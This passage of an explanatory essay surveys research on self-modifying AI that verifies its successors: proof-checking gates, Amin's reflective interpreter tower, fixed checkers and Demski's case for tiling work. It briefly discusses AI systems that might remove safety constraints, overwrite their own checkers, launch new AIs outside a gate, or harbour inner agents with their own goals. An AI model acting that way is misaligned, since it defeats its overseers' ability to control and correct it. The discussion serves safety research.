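One standard method sorts the states of the world into a few groups and lists every move between groups that the program might make. In the register game, the groups could be "registers empty", "winning pair" and "losing pair". If the list contains no move into "losing pair", the program is safe. The list may include moves that never happen, which makes the check stricter than necessary but never too lenient. A computer can carry out the whole check without assuming that the successor's own proofs are sound.

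This works well for systems whose behaviour somebody can describe in advance. To apply it to a successor that discovers new ways to act, the AI would have to know which groups to use and which moves are possible, but the successor is valuable partly because it will find moves the AI didn't think of.

The difficulty increases over many generations. The first AI might verify the second in detail, but the millionth will follow design principles the first has never encountered. The first AI can only argue in general terms that every version builds only safe successors because its own predecessor did. This is the trust step again, and checking the next program's code in detail doesn't provide it.

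The verification approach is still stronger than this reply suggests. If every version must come with a proof that some fixed program can check, the builders only have to trust that program and don't have to approve later versions in advance.

### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a system of this kind. She starts from *reflection*, an old idea in programming languages that lets a running program inspect and change the rules by which it runs. Researchers built reflective languages from the 1980s onwards, but it was very hard to prove anything about a program that could change the meaning of its own instructions, and most of the field turned to more restricted methods. Amin thinks reflection is worth another try because proof checkers have become practical for large programs and language models can now write both the changes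 and the proofs.

Her design has three components. The *substrate* is the system that will change. The *proposer*, which could be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The *gate* checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change. Only the gate has to be trustworthy, because a proposer that invents bad proofs wastes time but can't get them past the gate.

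In her main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The user's program runs on an interpreter at level 1, which runs on an interpreter at level 2, and so on. A program can change its own interpreter, but the change must pass a gate between the two levels. The gate accepts a change only if every program that already gave a result still gives the same result. Logicians call such a change a *conservative extension*. The proposer must prove that its change qualifies, and the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, a small program that checks proofs, verifies the proof.

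Amin's examples use a notation in which (+ 1 2) means "add 1 and 2":

| Proposed change | Effect on (2 3 4) | Effect on (+ 1 2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a number at the front as an instruction to multiply. | becomes 24, since 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 | still 3 | admitted |
| Double every numerical result. | – | would become 6 | refused |

The first change gives a meaning to an expression that had none. The second would alter existing results, so no valid proof for it exists.

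The guarantee holds through any number of changes. If the second version preserves every result of the first, and the third preserves every result of the second, then the third preserves every result of the first. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because each change comes with its own finished proof.

A gate's rule can also change if the gate one level up approves. This makes the design more flexible than a single fixed gate, but it isn't a full self-rewrite. Lean's kernel checks the proofs independently of the tower, and the system relies on the kernel staying trustworthy. If a program in the tower could replace the kernel with one that used different axioms, the system would need the trust step again.

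A system can still replace its checker in some cases. In 2009, Jared Davis completed Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a very simple proof checker and can switch to a more powerful one. Before switching, it must prove that every statement the new checker accepts also has a proof the original would accept. The new checker can use much shorter proofs, so it works far faster. But the switch adds no axioms, the original checker still defines what counts as a theorem, and the rule that permits the switch stays the same.

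Amin's guarantee is also narrower than safety. It protects existing results whether they are right or wrong, so under this rule nobody could correct an interpreter that added two numbers incorrectly. Nor does it ensure that a new feature is good. The gate would equally accept a change that made a number at the front mean addition. A designer could write a different rule, such as "the program never sends private data over the network", and ask for proofs of that. For an AI that acts in the world, the hard part would be writing a rule that captures what people want, which a proof checker can't do.

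Amin leaves several theoretical questions open, including which kinds of gate are incompatible with which kinds of system. She also lists as open the proof theory of repeated reflection, the branch of logic that studies the towers of trust discussed above.

### Whether a fixed top level is enough

Many people think a system like this is enough. One program at the top stays fixed, and everything beneath it can become more powerful without limit. The fixed part can be short enough for people to verify thoroughly, and it gives them something definite to prove theorems about. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar idea, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

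An AI with a fixed checker can't adopt stronger axioms, but nearly all the mathematics that engineers use fits within ZFC, and a designer could add a few layers of trust at the start. The AI could probably make a great deal of progress in designing chips, networks and algorithms before it needed an axiom its checker lacked. Zhang and colleagues also observe that every system people build has some fixed boundary, even if only its hardware and objective are fixed. On this view, full self-rewriting is an extreme case that no engineer has to attempt.

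Physical hardware is a weaker boundary than a fixed program, though, because it doesn't stop an AI from overwriting its checker or building another machine without one. The gate in Amin's tower controls only changes to the interpreters, so it wouldn't stop a program from using its ordinary permissions to start a new AI elsewhere.

In a 2024 discussion, Demski gave a different answer to a reader who wanted to assume a fixed top level in the learning algorithm. He pointed out that when people train a system without understanding the algorithm it ends up using, they can't rule out *inner agents*, which are processes inside the trained network that pursue their own goals and may have opinions about self-improvement. An inner agent can plan to build a successor even if the training program never changes. He added that proving what the system will eventually settle into isn't enough, because interesting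 learning systems take too long to get there.

The reader replied that a good guarantee would have to show that any such inner process is too limited to improve itself, and agreed that this is very hard, which narrows the disagreement between the two sides. A fixed top level removes the problem of self-trust only if it controls what the levels beneath it do. Researchers can often establish this for a program that checks proofs about other programs, but they can't yet do so for a training algorithm that produces a large neural network.

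Someone also has to decide when the fixed part needs to change. Suppose the designers of a gate discover after ten years that its rule is wrong. If people can replace the rule, then the whole system, including those people, can rewrite itself after all, and they need some standard for judging the new rule. They will probably use ordinary judgement, as people do when they amend a constitution. This may work well, but it depends on their understanding the system well enough. If they come to rely on the AI's advice about the new rule, the AI's reasoning will help decide what its own checker accepts.

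### Whether the logical model bears on real AI

A more basic objection is that real AI may look nothing like an agent that searches for proofs. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the critic who counted ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI argued that the research would therefore have to beat other ways of reducing the danger, such as teaching people to reason better or helping those who care about the world's welfare into positions of influence. He would have bet heavily on these alternatives. He considered the reply that if there are so many possible models, preparation is hopeless, so one may as well assume there are few, but he still preferred to wait.

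Other critics asked for an example of a realistic system that needs to make a good change to itself but can't because of Löb's theorem. Defenders could offer only toy models. They said they couldn't specify a realistic self-rewriting AI that runs into this obstacle because they couldn't specify any realistic general AI. That was a fair answer in 2013. Researchers have since built systems that rewrite much of their own code, and neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor the hyperagents ran into the obstacle.

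This is evidence against the idea that self-improvement will stall without a better theory, but weaker evidence against the idea that safe full self-rewriting needs one. The new systems avoid the obstacle by testing a successor instead of trying to justify it in general terms, and they can't rewrite the program that scores the test.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had not predicted that AI progress would stop. In the discussion of their draft, a participant objected that an AI doesn't need an answer to Löb's theorem to be intelligent, since people don't have one either. He was told that nobody had said it did, and that the research concerned AI that is safe as well as capable. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone able to build a safe AI would by then no longer be troubled by the problem, and might even solve it as a side effect of other work. He thought it neither obvious nor certain that working on the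 problem directly would help. He worked on it because a precise problem lets researchers check whether a proof works, which he considered more valuable than exchanging intuitions.

Another participant defended the research without relying on self-modification. Like the chess player in Arbital's example, an agent that looks for information needs some reason to expect that its later self will use it well. A designer could instead build in the rule "information is good", but then the agent would have no way to tell when the rule was wrong. On this argument, even an AI with fixed code needs reasons to trust its own future thinking. Logical induction partly describes such reasons, so there has been more progress on this part of the problem than on replacing a proof checker.

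In 2024 Demski gave his reasons for continuing this work, although he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. His main practical reason also applies to an AI that nobody intends to let modify itself. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its builders are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets the chance. He would rather have constraints that the AI would choose to keep. A tiling theorem would establish which constraints an AI would keep, and under what conditions.

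He also sees tiling as a general study of when one mind can trust another. Most of the results so far concern an AI trusting a later version of itself, but people deciding whether to hand a task to a more capable AI face much the same problem, since they can't predict its actions in detail either. His remaining reasons are that the requirement to tile exposes faults in theories of rational choice that otherwise look sound, and that similar results might help AI systems with different goals cooperate.

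These reasons make the research worth doing even if no AI ever performs a full self-rewrite, but they don't show that it will be ready in time to help. Demski expected it to take a long time before tiling results could yield advice that wasn't already obvious. He also knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling in the past and still did.
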